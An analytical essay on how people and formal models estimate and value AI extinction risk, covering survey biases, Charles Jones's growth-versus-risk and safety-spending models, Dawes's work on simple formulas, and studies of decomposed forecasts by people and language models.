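In *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber asked people about extinction directly, adapting a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit. It compares three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Nearly everybody ranks them in that order, from best to worst. The question is whether the larger loss lies between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third. Parfit thought the loss between the second and third was much larger, because extinction also prevents all later generations from existing.

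Across several studies with 2,507 participants in Britain and the United States, most people disagreed with Parfit. They wanted to prevent extinction but did not find it uniquely bad. In one study, only about 23% chose the last step, from near-extinction to extinction, as the larger loss. That share roughly doubled when the catastrophe sterilized people instead of killing them, and when the victims were zebras. It reached about 77% when participants learned that the survivors would go on to build an extremely good future. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people normally focus on the immediate deaths and overlook the long-term consequences.

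The effect of the prompts suggests that many people had not considered the future at all, so a model that included future generations might have changed their answers. But some philosophers hold that nobody is harmed by never being born, and they could give the same answer as the majority after long reflection, so that answer is not a mistake in the way that underestimating an epidemic is.

People's estimates of the probability of extinction are even less stable. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 912 college graduates for the chance of human extinction by 2100, as a percentage. The median answers were 5% for all causes and 2% for AI. In a follow-up survey, people from the same sample filled in the X in "a 1-in-X chance" after seeing ten examples, including a coin toss (1 in 2), death by lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). The median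 fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction from all causes and 1 in 30 million for extinction by AI. Since 2% is 1 in 50, the new format lowered the estimate for AI by a factor of 600,000.

Nobody knows how much of the change came from the format and how much from the examples. A reader who commented on *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the institute's post about the research, suggested separating the two by giving some people percentages with very unlikely examples and others "1 in X" with ordinary ones. An employee of the institute, speaking personally, said the size of the effect had surprised the team, but that the effect would probably be smaller among experts and skilled forecasters, who are more used to such questions. The commenter replied that even a thousandth of the effect would matter. At the least, a survey of the general public is a poor source for the risk parameter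 in a model.

### From laboratory biases to global risks

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one of the earliest writers on AI catastrophe, used such experiments to argue in *Cognitive Biases Potentially Affecting Judgment of Global Risks* (2008) that people will misjudge global risks. People judge how likely an event is partly by how easily they can recall examples. Nobody can recall a human extinction, so he argues that people will tend to underrate its likelihood. He also argues that billions of deaths will add little to their concern because of scope insensitivity, the tendency for concern to grow very little as the number of victims rises. Yudkowsky thinks numbers this large may even put people into a different mode of thinking, in which they talk about the end of humanity more casually than about the death of one child.

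Some of the biases Yudkowsky describes can make people overestimate a risk. People often judge a detailed story more likely than one of its own parts, though it can't be, so a vivid account of an AI takeover can seem more probable than it is. Yudkowsky also warns that people who learn about biases may use that knowledge only to dismiss arguments they already dislike. His case therefore supports distrust of intuitions about extinction in general, but it doesn't establish that the risk is higher than most people think.

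Other psychologists deny that the flat valuations are errors. Daniel Kahneman, Ilana Ritov and David Schkade argued in *Economic Preferences or Attitude Expressions?* (1999) that people who name a price for saving birds are using dollars to express how strongly they feel about the issue. A person can be equally upset about 2,000 oil-soaked birds and 200,000 without believing that the two losses are equal. This is a plausible reading of the bird survey, but it doesn't excuse the participants whose estimates of an epidemic contradicted each other. Intuition would also still be a poor basis for a budget, because people can't work out how much to spend from a feeling that doesn't respond to numbers.

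The experiments show that unaided judgment fails on some tasks that are easy with arithmetic, but this isn't evidence that a model of AI catastrophe would correct those errors, because most of the model's inputs come from the same unaided judgment.

### What a 1% risk is worth

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025), Charles Jones takes AI technology as given and calculates how much society should spend to make it safer. He has also modeled the tradeoff between growth and extinction risk.

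US agencies value a life at about $10 million when they assess safety rules. The figure summarizes what people give up to avoid small risks. For example, if each of 100,000 people would pay $100 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 chance of death, then together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. Jones applies this to a 1% risk that AI kills everyone:

1% × $10 million = $100,000 per person

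GDP per person in the United States is about $85,000 a year, so removing the risk would be worth more than everything the country produces in a year. If the catastrophe came within 10 or 20 years, the payments could be spread over time at 5% to 10% of income a year. Few people would guess a figure like that by intuition, and Jones reaches it without counting future generations.

The calculation so far assumes that money can remove the whole risk. Jones's full model drops this assumption. In the baseline, spending can eliminate at most half of the 1% risk, and spending a full year's GDP would eliminate half of that half, leaving 0.75%. The danger comes after ten years. A quick approximation then recommends spending 40% of GDP every year. Solving the model exactly gives 15.8%, because each further dollar hurts more and buys less safety. Changing one input at a time gives the following results:

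| Change from the baseline | Recommended spending (share of GDP per year) |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| The risk is 0.5%, not 1% | 8.3% |
| Spending can eliminate at most 20% of the risk, not 50% | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the avoidable risk, not 50% | 7.2% |
| A life is worth $5 million, not $10 million | 8.3% |
| One future generation, as large as today's population, also counts | 29.5% |

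The table makes the conclusion look more robust than it is, because the inputs can all be wrong at once. When Jones drew the inputs at random 10 million times, the average recommended spending was 8.1% of GDP, but in about a third of the runs the best policy was to spend nothing, mostly because the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it. The 8.1% deserves little weight, since Jones chose the ranges himself and nobody has measured how much each dollar reduces the risk. In slides from August 2025, he settled on the more modest claim that spending a third of 1% of GDP, or $100 billion, is easy to justify.

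Jones also offers Covid as a benchmark. Americans lost nearly 4% of GDP by cutting back economic activity in response to a disease with a mortality risk of about 0.3%, and many experts put the risk from AI higher than that. But the comparison is hard to reconcile with the figure of $10 million per life. At that value, avoiding a 0.3% risk is worth $30,000 a person, or about 35% of a year's GDP per head. If giving up 4% of GDP had removed a 0.3% risk completely, the implied value would be only about $1.1 million per life. The true figure could be quite different, because nobody knows exactly how many deaths the cutback prevented and most victims were old. Jones says there is little reason to think 4% was the right amount.

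Judith Chevalier, an economist at Yale, uses asteroids as a case more like extinction. *Existential AI risk* (Chevalier, 2025) puts the yearly chance of an asteroid destroying the United States, or a large part of it, at about 2.4 in a million. She guesses that NASA's program has halved that chance, at a generously estimated cost of $3 billion. Over ten years, this lowers the risk by 12 in a million, which prevents about 4,100 expected deaths in a population of 340 million, at roughly $0.75 million each. The comparable figure in Jones's model is $7.5 million, because an average 40-year-old would have only 30 years left to lose when the danger arrives.

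This changes the recommendation completely. In Jones's model, spending anything is worthwhile only if the following product is greater than 1:

Share of avoidable risk removed by a year's GDP × years until the danger × value of removing the avoidable risk, in years of GDP

The baseline gives 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. With Chevalier's value of life, the product is 0.3, and optimal spending in the model is zero. Somebody who put the risk at 5%, a median answer in one large survey of AI researchers, and kept the other baseline values would get 1.5 and still favor some spending. So two people who accept the model could disagree about whether to spend anything because one bases the value of life on safety regulations and the other on asteroid defense.

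Which value to use depends partly on the dispute over whether people's judgments reflect their attitudes or their errors. Chevalier says that the public may regard extinction as less bad than the sum of the individual deaths, in which case Jones is wrong to multiply. Or people may care a great deal but understand tiny probabilities poorly. A 2023 Pew survey she cites gives some support to the second reading: only 9% of Americans opposed asteroid defense by NASA, and 60% called it a top priority. A third possibility is that each country hopes others will pay, since deflecting an asteroid protects every country. If low spending comes from confusion or from waiting for others, it's a bad guide to what people value, and using $0.75 million in the model would repeat the original mistake.

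The risk estimate has the same weakness. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked the public for the chance of extinction as a percentage, the median answer was 2%. In the other format, the median was 1 in 30 million. Recommended spending under Jones's model is 23.2% of GDP a year with the first estimate and zero with the second.

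## Experiments comparing formulas and decomposed estimates with unaided judgment

Psychologists have compared formulas with unaided judgment since the 1950s, on questions where they could find out who was right.

### Experts against formulas

The psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed early comparisons of expert judgment and formulas in a 1954 book. In a typical study, an expert and a formula both make a prediction about a person from the same facts, such as test scores and grades. The expert weighs the facts by judgment ("clinical" prediction), while the formula combines them by a fixed rule ("statistical" prediction). Researchers then compare both predictions with what happened. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) recounts that the formulas predicted better, and that by 1965 Meehl knew of only one study in which the experts had done better, which another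 psychologist soon disputed.

In a 2000 meta-analysis of 136 studies, William Grove and colleagues found that 63 favored the formula, 8 favored the expert and 65 were roughly a tie. So the formula rarely did worse than the expert, but in nearly half the studies it did little or no better.

Statisticians normally choose a formula's weights by fitting them to past cases. Dawes, a psychologist at the University of Oregon, tested how much the weights matter. The table gives the correlation between prediction and outcome in four of his comparisons. A correlation of 1 would mean the predictions were perfect, and 0 would mean they were useless.

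| Prediction | Experts or other judges | Formula imitating the judge | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, tested on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis in patients | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Student grades (judges in Illinois) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Student grades (judges in Oregon) | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Professors' later ratings of students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

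Equal weights predicted better than the judges in all four rows, and better than the fitted weights in three. With few past cases, fitted weights reflect chance patterns in the sample. Dawes says a modeler needs 15 or 20 cases per predictor before fitting is worthwhile.

The second column of numbers is the strangest. To produce it, researchers recorded a judge's ratings of many cases, fitted a formula to the ratings, and used the formula in the judge's place. The formula contained nothing the judge hadn't known, yet it predicted better. The likely reason is consistency. A judge who is tired, or who has just seen a brilliant applicant, may give two similar people different marks. If the ratings are a steady policy plus random noise, then:

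Judge's correlation with the outcome = policy's correlation × √(share of variation due to the policy)

A policy's correlation with the outcome drops from 0.50 to 0.35 when half the variation in the ratings is noise. The correlations for the Illinois judges and their formulas differed by about the same amount.

Dawes and Bernard Corrigan then drew the weights at random, keeping only whether each predictor should raise or lower the prediction. They made 10,000 such formulas for each task, and on average these did about as well as the imitations of the judges, or better. The weights matter little here because different weighted sums of the same predictors mostly agree. Even X + 2Y and 2X + Y have a correlation of 0.80 when X and Y are uncorrelated.

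In the one published exception, loan officers had to pick out the 30 firms among 60 that would go bankrupt. They classified 74% correctly, compared with 72% for the formulas that imitated them. After another psychologist rescaled the financial ratios, most of the formulas beat the officers they imitated. The ratio of assets to liabilities, used alone, classified 80% correctly, a figure Dawes cites with approval. The reversal weakens the claim that formulas remove discretion, because whether the officers or the formulas did better depended on how the analyst prepared the data.

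Experts are still needed to identify the features a formula uses, even when they combine those features poorly themselves. Dawes describes doctors who examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease. The doctors' overall ratings of severity did not predict how long the patients lived, but a formula using the features they had noted did.

### What a formula needs

Equal-weight formulas look promising for AI risk because they don't need data from past catastrophes. But someone still has to know whether each factor raises or lowers the risk, since a formula with the wrong sign would be consistently wrong. Everyone agrees that better grades count in an applicant's favor, but experts disagree about whether publishing a model's weights makes catastrophe less likely, by letting outsiders study the model, or more likely, by letting anyone remove its safeguards.

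Dawes's formulas also produce rankings rather than probabilities. They can identify the stronger of two applicants, but they cannot estimate either applicant's chance of failing. A similar scorecard might help a regulator decide which AI developer to inspect first, but it could not establish whether the risk of extinction is 1% or one in a million.

Dawes considered outcomes that nobody can measure or that are decades away. He argued that critics had no reason to expect judgment to hold up better than formulas over long periods, and had produced no example in 25 years. That is a fair answer about students' careers, but Dawes shifts the burden of proof to his critics without giving evidence about the distant future.

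His best example of a formula helping without a record of outcomes comes from Denver. In 1974 the police wanted a new bullet, and civil liberties groups objected that it would cause worse injuries. The researchers Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman asked policymakers what a bullet should achieve, then asked ballistics experts to rate each bullet on stopping power, risk of serious injury and danger to bystanders. The policymakers couldn't agree on weights, so the researchers weighted the three equally. They found a bullet with more stopping power and less risk of injury than the one in use, and the city adopted it. The weights probably contributed little. Both sides had assumed that a more effective bullet must be more harmful, and rating the two qualities separately showed this was false. People arguing about AI rules could separate their values from their factual claims in the same way,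 though Denver had experts who understood how bullets behave.

Calculating can also change the judgment it is supposed to check. Dawes's crudest formula predicts whether a couple is happy by subtracting how often they argue from how often they make love. Its correlation with couples' ratings of their happiness was 0.40 in an Oregon sample and 0.81 in a Texas sample, where the couples gave their ratings after keeping count. Harford (2026), in *The surprising power of simple predictions*, advises asking about happiness first, because the count can provoke a crisis. One woman looked at her totals and decided to get a divorce. Forecasters who calculate a probability of AI catastrophe before consulting their intuition have the same problem, since their intuitive estimate may just match the calculated one.

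### Splitting an estimate into parts

Formulas of this kind suit a stream of similar cases, but decomposition can also work on a single question. It splits one hard estimate into several easier ones and combines them. Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975), in *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, tested it on 151 students at the Wharton School. About half estimated quantities such as US tobacco production directly. The others answered questions about the parts, such as how many people smoked and how much. Decomposition did significantly better in nine of 13 comparisons and worse in only one. For tobacco, 64% of direct estimates were wrong by a factor of ten or more, compared with 20% of the decomposed ones.

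The hardest question was about a contest in which Philadelphia high schools competed for a free rock concert by sending in handwritten postcards advertising chewing gum. Students had to guess how many cards arrived. The answer was 66.5 million, but the original paper misprinted it as 66.5 billion, and later papers repeated the error.

Armstrong and colleagues expected errors in the parts to offset one another. Their four sub-questions show how this could happen. The true parts below are invented to fit the true total, and so are the guesses:

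| Part | True value | Guess | Guess ÷ truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in the Philadelphia area | 5 million | 4 million | 0.80 |
| Share in high school | 7% | 10% | 1.43 |
| Share of those taking part | 38% | 60% | 1.58 |
| Cards per participant | 500 | 200 | 0.40 |
| **Total cards** | **66.5 million** | **48 million** | **0.72** |

The last guess is too low by a factor of 2.5, but the total is too low by a factor of only 1.4. If all four guesses had been off by the same factors but all too low, the total would have been 9.4 million, about a seventh of the true value. The real students' errors cancelled much less. In the two groups that faced this question, the median split estimate was wrong by factors of 148 and 185, which was still better than the direct estimates, which were wrong by factors of 831 and 351.

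Nearly twenty years later, *Judgmental Decomposition* (MacGregor and Armstrong 1994) found that decomposition was riskier than it had seemed. The study gave ten questions to 280 people. Six of the questions had answers in the millions or billions, and decomposition improved the estimates for five of them. The typical error fell from a factor of 93 to 1.9 for the number of car accidents in a year, and from 46 to 6.9 for world wheat production. The paper reports an overall gain of roughly 20-fold, but it calculates this by subtracting one error factor from the other. Dividing them gives a median improvement of about fourfold.

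Splitting the question made estimates worse for three of the four questions with small answers. People who directly guessed how many Argentines moved to the United States each year (the answer was 2,800) were off by a factor of 5, while those who split the question were off by a factor of 47. One of the parts was the US population, which people typically got wrong by a factor of two, and overall the parts were no easier to estimate than the total.

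So splitting an estimate helps when the whole is very hard to picture and the parts are easier. Extinction by AI is hard to picture, but a person may have no better idea of whether an advanced AI would seek power than of whether it would cause a catastrophe. MacGregor and Armstrong suggested that very small quantities, such as the chance of dying from botulism, might also count as extreme, but they tested only large ones. People also disagree about whether the probability of extinction by AI is very small.

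The other danger is that errors in the parts may run in the same direction. If two parts are each 20% too high, their product is 44% too high. Joseph Carlsmith's argument for AI catastrophe has six premises, and someone who is generally pessimistic about AI might set each premise's probability 20% too high, which would roughly triple the result. MacGregor's later handbook chapter, *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation*, repeats the warning that multiplication is especially sensitive to such correlated errors.

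Splitting a question into parts did not make people more likely to get within 10% of the truth. People who guessed directly expected 39% of their answers to be that close, and 11% were. Those who split the question expected 33% to be that close, and 9% were. They did avoid some enormous mistakes, and they were slightly less overconfident.

### How the split can drive the answer

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler argued in *Support Theory* (1994) that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, and that a more detailed description of the same event usually seems more probable. Better arithmetic does not fix this problem. People tend to give "death from a traffic accident, drowning, electrocution or any other accident" a higher probability than "death from an accident", though the two mean the same thing. The longer version reminds them of cases they would otherwise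 have missed. Physicians estimating the chances of different diagnoses also gave too little weight to possibilities that nobody had listed.

The theory treats a judged probability as a share of the total evidence that comes to mind:

Judged probability = support for the event ÷ (support for the event + support for the alternative)

Suppose a person has 1 unit of support for "AI catastrophe" and 9 for "no catastrophe", and so gives catastrophe a 10% chance. An interviewer can change this answer without teaching the person anything about AI. If the interviewer replaces "AI catastrophe" with a list (an engineered pandemic, a seizure of power, an automated war, or some other route) and this doubles its support, the answer rises to 18%. If the interviewer instead lists ways to avoid catastrophe, such as working safety methods, a treaty or a halt in progress, and this doubles the support for "no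 catastrophe", the answer falls to 5%.

This could bias an AI risk model in either direction. Adding up separate routes to catastrophe encourages high estimates, while multiplying the probabilities of a chain of necessary conditions probably encourages low ones, because it draws attention to all the places where the chain could break. A longer list doesn't always raise the estimate, either. Other psychologists found that naming only unlikely examples of an event could make it seem less probable than naming none, so an essay that mentions only killer nanobots might make catastrophe seem less likely to its readers.

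A modeler can easily check for this by asking one group about routes to catastrophe and another about routes to safety, then seeing whether their probabilities add up to 100%. Any gap gives a rough idea of how much of the estimate comes from the wording. Even if there is no gap, both groups may have missed the same route.

### Decomposition by language models

Language models now let researchers test decomposition on hundreds of real forecasts. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) had an AI system forecast 500 events in late 2025, such as court rulings and regulatory decisions. They then had it research and forecast three to five sub-questions for each event before forecasting the event again. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and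 the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better, and always forecasting 50% scores 0.25.

The sub-questions improved the score from 0.141 to 0.132. When Bosse and colleagues repeatedly resampled the questions, the version with sub-questions scored better 94.4% of the time. But that version also drew on more research, most of which the system did two days later, so splitting the question may not explain all of the improvement. The score improved because the probabilities matched actual frequencies better, although the forecasts became slightly worse at distinguishing events that would happen from those that wouldn't.

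Telling a language model to split the question, without giving it more evidence, seems to help less. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) compared many instructions with a plain prompt. Breaking the event into parts, or the period into shorter periods, made no significant difference. An instruction to reason by Bayes' theorem made the Brier score worse by 0.03.

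A forecaster may also break a question into the wrong subquestions. In *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026) had language models forecast 59 college basketball games, nine times each, from a fixed set of scouting reports. Beforehand, each model read the same reports and predicted which factual questions its forecasts would disagree on. Its predictions matched the actual disagreements less often than a random shuffle would have. Before one game, a model named free throws, but its forecasts differed over how many turnovers a team had forced in an earlier game. The mismatch may partly reflect that the advance questions were broad and the later ones specific. The study also measured only what the forecasts disagreed about, which need not be what decided the games.

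People who model AI catastrophe usually divide the question into parts first and estimate the numbers afterward. If they are no better than these models at predicting where they will disagree, they would do better to write several complete arguments independently, compare them, and divide the question where the arguments diverge.

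## Theory: one growth–risk model worked through

Splitting the case for catastrophe into parts produces a probability, but someone still has to decide what probability is acceptable. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023), later published in a journal as *The AI Dilemma* (Jones, 2024), models that decision. Jones assumes that AI brings both fast growth and some chance of extinction, and works out how much risk a given amount of growth would justify. The model doesn't explain how AI would kill anyone, so it isn't quite what Cowen asked for.

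### When to switch the AI off

In the simpler of Jones's two models, a planner who cares about everyone equally chooses how long to run an advanced AI. The symbols are:

- T: the number of years the AI runs
- g: yearly growth in consumption while it runs, set at 10%
- δ: the chance per year that it kills everyone, set at 1% or 2%
- c: yearly consumption per person, where 1 is today's US average of about $40,000 (c₀ is the starting level)
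- u(c): the utility of a year lived at that level of consumption, with death counted as zero
- N and ρ: the number of people, and the discount rate

Jones simplifies by letting everything happen at once. The planner picks T, and the whole gain and the whole risk arrive immediately. People survive with probability e^(−δT), and if they do, they consume c₀e^(gT) every year forever. For N people, a constant utility of u(c) a year, discounted at ρ, adds up to N × u(c)/ρ. So:

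Expected welfare = e^(−δT) × (N/ρ) × u(c₀e^(gT))

The quickest way to find the best T is to take logarithms, which turn the product into a sum:

Log of expected welfare = −δT + log(N/ρ) + log u(c)

Suppose the planner runs the AI slightly longer. The survival term, −δT, falls at rate δ. The utility term rises at rate g × c × u′(c)/u(c), where u′(c) is the utility of one more unit of consumption. The term with N and ρ stays the same, because it doesn't contain T. The planner should stop when the loss has caught up with the gain:

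v(c) = u(c) / (c × u′(c)) = g/δ

Here v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. For a 40-year-old with 40 years left, the usual value of $10 million per life comes to $250,000 a year. That is roughly six times what an average American consumes in a year, so v is about 6 today. The AI should run until people are rich enough for v to reach g/δ.

The population N and the discount rate ρ have dropped out of the rule, so counting billions of future lives doesn't make the planner more cautious, contrary to what many people would expect. A larger population or a longer future increases the loss from extinction and the gain from growth in the same proportion. The discount rate drops out only because Jones lets everything happen at once, and it matters a great deal in his second model, where growth takes time.

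To get numbers, Jones needs a utility function. He uses a standard one in which the curvature γ sets how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer. At γ = 2 it is u(c) = ū − 1/c, where ū is a constant that makes life better than death. Then u′(c) is 1/c², and v(c) works out at ūc − 1. The rest is short:

- Today c is 1 and v is 6, so ū must be 7 and v(c) = 7c − 1.
- With 10% growth and a 1% yearly risk, g/δ is 10.
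- Solving 7c − 1 = 10 gives c = 1.57, so consumption rises by 57%.
- At 10% a year, that takes 4.5 years.
- The chance of extinction over that time is 1 − e^(−0.045), or about 4%.

With log utility (γ = 1), the value of life rises far more slowly, as v(c) = 6 + log c. It reaches 10 when log c reaches 4, a 55-fold increase in consumption. That takes 40 years and carries a 33% chance of extinction. For comparison, US income per person has grown about 18-fold since 1870.

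If the yearly risk is 2%, g/δ is only 5. Today's value of life is already 6, so the planner should never switch the AI on, with either utility function. Switching it on makes sense only if the yearly risk is below 10%/6, or about 1.7%. Above that, the planner should leave it off at any curvature of 1 or more, because Jones sets today's value of life at 6 in every version.

Jones's table stops at 1%, but his formula also covers lower risks:

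| Yearly risk | Log utility: years of AI | Log utility: total risk | γ = 2: years of AI | γ = 2: total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1% | 40 | 33% | 4.5 | 4.4% |
| 0.5% | 140 | 50% | 11 | 5.3% |
| 0.1% | 940 | 61% | 27 | 2.6% |

With log utility, a safer AI is more likely to kill everyone eventually, because the planner runs it for much longer. As the yearly risk approaches zero, the total risk of extinction approaches 63%. This result is a reason to distrust either log utility or the intuition that safer technology means a safer world.

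The one-in-three figure is also less definite than it sounds, because the planner barely prefers 40 years of AI to 20. Under log utility, 40 years raise expected welfare by about 12%. Stopping after 20 would keep more than three-quarters of that gain and cut the chance of extinction to 18%.

Under the same rule, people with different incomes would make different choices. At γ = 2 and a 1% risk, somebody who consumes more than about $63,000 a year would never want the AI switched on. At a 2% risk, somebody who consumes $20,000 would still run it for about five years. In *At what point do we decide AI’s risks outweigh its promise?*, a 2024 article from Stanford's economic policy institute (SIEPR), Jones said that poorer countries may be more willing to take the risk than rich ones, and that the entrepreneurs who design AI may tolerate more risk than the average person.

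### How much risk a better future can justify

In Jones's second model, society either adopts AI permanently or never does. Now δ is the one-time probability of extinction at adoption. Growth takes time, and AI may lower the mortality rate. The result is a risk cutoff, the highest probability of extinction at which adopting AI is still worthwhile.

The population grows at b − m, the birth rate minus the mortality rate. At γ = 2, with today's population and consumption both set to 1, the value of the future is:

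Welfare = 7/(ρ − b + m) − 1/(ρ − b + m + g)

Jones sets ρ − b at 1%. Without AI, mortality is 1% a year, which means a life expectancy of 100, and consumption grows at 2%. Welfare is then 7/0.02 − 1/0.04, or 325. If AI raises growth to 10%, welfare is 7/0.02 − 1/0.12, or about 342. Adopting AI is worthwhile if the chance of survival times 342 is more than 325, so the cutoff is 4.9%. The full set of cutoffs is:

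| Curvature (γ) | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, mortality halved | Infinite consumption, mortality halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (nearly log) | 35.0% | 93.4% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

Infinite consumption represents a singularity, in which growth accelerates without limit. At γ = 2 it raises the cutoff only from 4.9% to 7.1%, because utility is 7 − 1/c and can never exceed 7. An average American already gets 6, so infinite consumption would add at most 1, a seventh of the maximum. Ordinary growth would deliver about half of that anyway, once later years are discounted, which leaves a fourteenth, or 7.1%. Log utility has no upper limit, so with infinite consumption any chance of survival above zero would justify adopting the AI.

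Halving mortality has a much larger effect because it adds years of life instead of adding consumption to each year. A second century of life is worth about as much per year as the first, whereas a second million dollars is worth much less than the first. Jones describes mortality and extinction as "in the same units". A person who faces a 1% yearly chance of dying from disease and a 1% chance of dying from AI cares only about the sum. The summary of Jones's 2023 Markus' Academy lecture describes this as trading "lives vs lives" instead of lives against consumption. Even if AI did not raise growth, halving mortality would justify a 25.8% risk at γ = 2. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* similarly finds that, for people alive now, even high probabilities of catastrophe are often worth accepting.

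The formula in the 2023 paper also assumes that mortality matters only through its effect on population growth, b − m. An AI that left mortality unchanged but raised the birth rate by half a percentage point would therefore justify the same 29% risk, though few people who would accept that risk for a 200-year life would accept it for a higher birth rate. If people had fewer children as they lived longer, so that the population grew no faster than before, halving mortality would justify no additional risk, and the cutoff would return to 4.9%.

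Jones notices part of this. He points out that a constant birth rate with lower mortality means permanently faster population growth, and offers another example to show that this doesn't matter. In it, a fixed number of people are born each year, nobody discounts the future, and AI doubles everyone's lifespan. A utilitarian would then accept up to a 50% risk. But the population doubles in this example too. A better defense is to read the formula as describing only people alive now, who discount their own future at 1% a year. The numbers stay the same, and those people do gain longer lives.

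The blog post *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model* changes how the model values population and assumes that AI raises population growth from 1% to 2% a year. The blogger puts the cutoff in Jones's original model at 30%. In the modified model, the cutoff is 52% if welfare rises in proportion to population, 36% if welfare rises with the logarithm of population, and 8% if each additional person counts for even less. Most arguments about AI risk omit the question of whether twice as many people would be twice as good, but in this model the answer determines whether a 10% risk is acceptable.

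Jones also tried discounting the future less. If AI doesn't lower mortality, this makes a planner more cautious about infinite consumption, and the cutoff at γ = 2 falls from 7.1% to 3.1%. If AI halves mortality, the cutoff rises from 30% to 91%, because calculating the future's value involves dividing by the effective discount rate, which is now very small. Jones lowers ρ − b to −0.45%, so that rate is 0.55% without AI and 0.05% with it. This makes the future about 11 times as valuable with AI, so a planner would accept a 10-in-11 chance of losing everything to get it.

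### What the algebra adds to intuition

A commenter on *Chad Jones paper modeling AI and x-risk vs growth*, a LessWrong post, argued that Jones's point "could be made just as well in words". In the commenter's version, people who care little about extremely good or bad futures won't give up much to reach the good ones or avoid the bad ones.

That account of curvature is fair. The contrast between a 57% rise in consumption and a 55-fold one and the small value of infinite wealth both follow directly from the choice of utility function. Someone who believes that Americans already have six-sevenths of the well-being that money can buy doesn't need a model to conclude that more money isn't worth a large risk. The algebra is useful here mainly because it translates "γ = 2" into that claim about Americans, which anybody can dispute.

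The commenter's summary leaves out mortality, which produced the result that surprised Jones. People can understand the direction once they hear it, since patients accept dangerous operations for the chance of a longer life. It is harder to guess that halving mortality would matter more than infinite wealth. This holds at both γ = 2 and γ = 3, so it is the paper's best candidate for a result people would have missed. However, the evidence that it is surprising is Jones's own report, and nobody seems to have asked other economists to predict the answer first.

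The size of the effect is much less secure than its direction. At γ = 2 and 10% growth, the cutoff falls from 29% to about 18% if ρ − b is 3% instead of 1%. If AI reduces mortality by a tenth instead of a half, the cutoff is just under 10%. Jones had no data on what AI would do to mortality and chose a large round number. In the first model, the best policy changes from 40 years of AI to none when the yearly risk rises from 1% to 2%, and he calls both risks "completely made up". The second model calculates the acceptable risk instead of assuming the actual one, but a government would still need to know the actual risk to use the result.

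### Is the model correcting intuition, or intuition the model?

Jones found that log utility would justify any risk short of certain extinction in exchange for infinite consumption. He called this result "unappealing" rather than concluding that people are too cautious, and noted that economists mostly use values of γ above 1 anyway.

The evidence on γ is less settled than that suggests. Economists can estimate γ from how the value people put on their lives rises with income. In Jones's model, a person who becomes 1% richer should value life about 2.2% more if γ is 2. *The Value of a Statistical Life* (Viscusi and Aldy, 2002) reviewed more than 60 studies and found a rise of only 0.5% to 0.6%. *The Income Elasticity of Global Values of a Statistical Life* (Masterman and Viscusi, 2018) found about 0.55% in richer countries and 1% in poorer ones. From estimates like these, *Discussion of “How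 Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”* (Lashkari, 2025) inferred a γ of about 0.3 to 0.8, below every value Jones used.

Jones had reviewed this evidence in an earlier paper, *Life and Growth*, and called direct evidence surprisingly hard to find. Studies that follow a country over time, instead of comparing people with different incomes, found that the value of life rises about twice as fast as income, which fits a γ near 2. Research on asset prices and labor supply also points to a γ above 1. So γ = 2 is defensible, but the data don't rule out the values that Jones rejected on intuition.

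If Lashkari's range is right, the simple model's result is even stranger than under log utility. With 10% growth and a 1% yearly risk, the value of a year of life never reaches ten years of consumption, however rich people become, so the planner never switches the AI off, even though running it forever makes extinction certain.

Jones can reasonably reject such results, because the judgment that no amount of wealth is worth near-certain extinction is probably more reliable than an economist's choice of utility function. A model that contradicts this judgment still helps to show which assumption to give up. But Jones then builds caution about a singularity into the model by choosing a bounded utility function, so he can't also count that caution as a discovery. The mortality result is different because he didn't choose γ to get it.

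He also applied the test unevenly. At γ = 2, utility falls below zero when a person consumes less than about $5,700 a year, which implies that such a person would be better off dead. At γ = 3, the threshold is about $11,000. Billions of people live on less than that, and almost all of them would disagree. This result should count against these values of γ if a bad result for infinitely rich people is a reason to reject log utility.

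Part of the trouble is that γ determines both how people value money at ordinary incomes, which economists can study, and whether utility has an upper limit at incomes nobody has ever had. Another function could have low curvature at today's incomes and still level off eventually. The limit might also rise over time. In *‘The AI Dilemma’* (2024), an Effective Altruism Forum post that summarizes and extends Jones's paper, Tom Houlden passes on an argument that an infinitely rich person today can live better than one could have a thousand years ago, because there are more things to buy. If AI keeps inventing medicines and other goods, Americans may be much further from the best possible life than the six-sevenths figure suggests.

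Jones reported the 91% cutoff as a surprise but kept it, though many readers would find it as unappealing as the result he rejected. In his September 2023 draft, he wrote that lower mortality could justify "any existential risk other than sure disaster". By November he had softened this to "large existential risks", although the numbers in the table hadn't changed.

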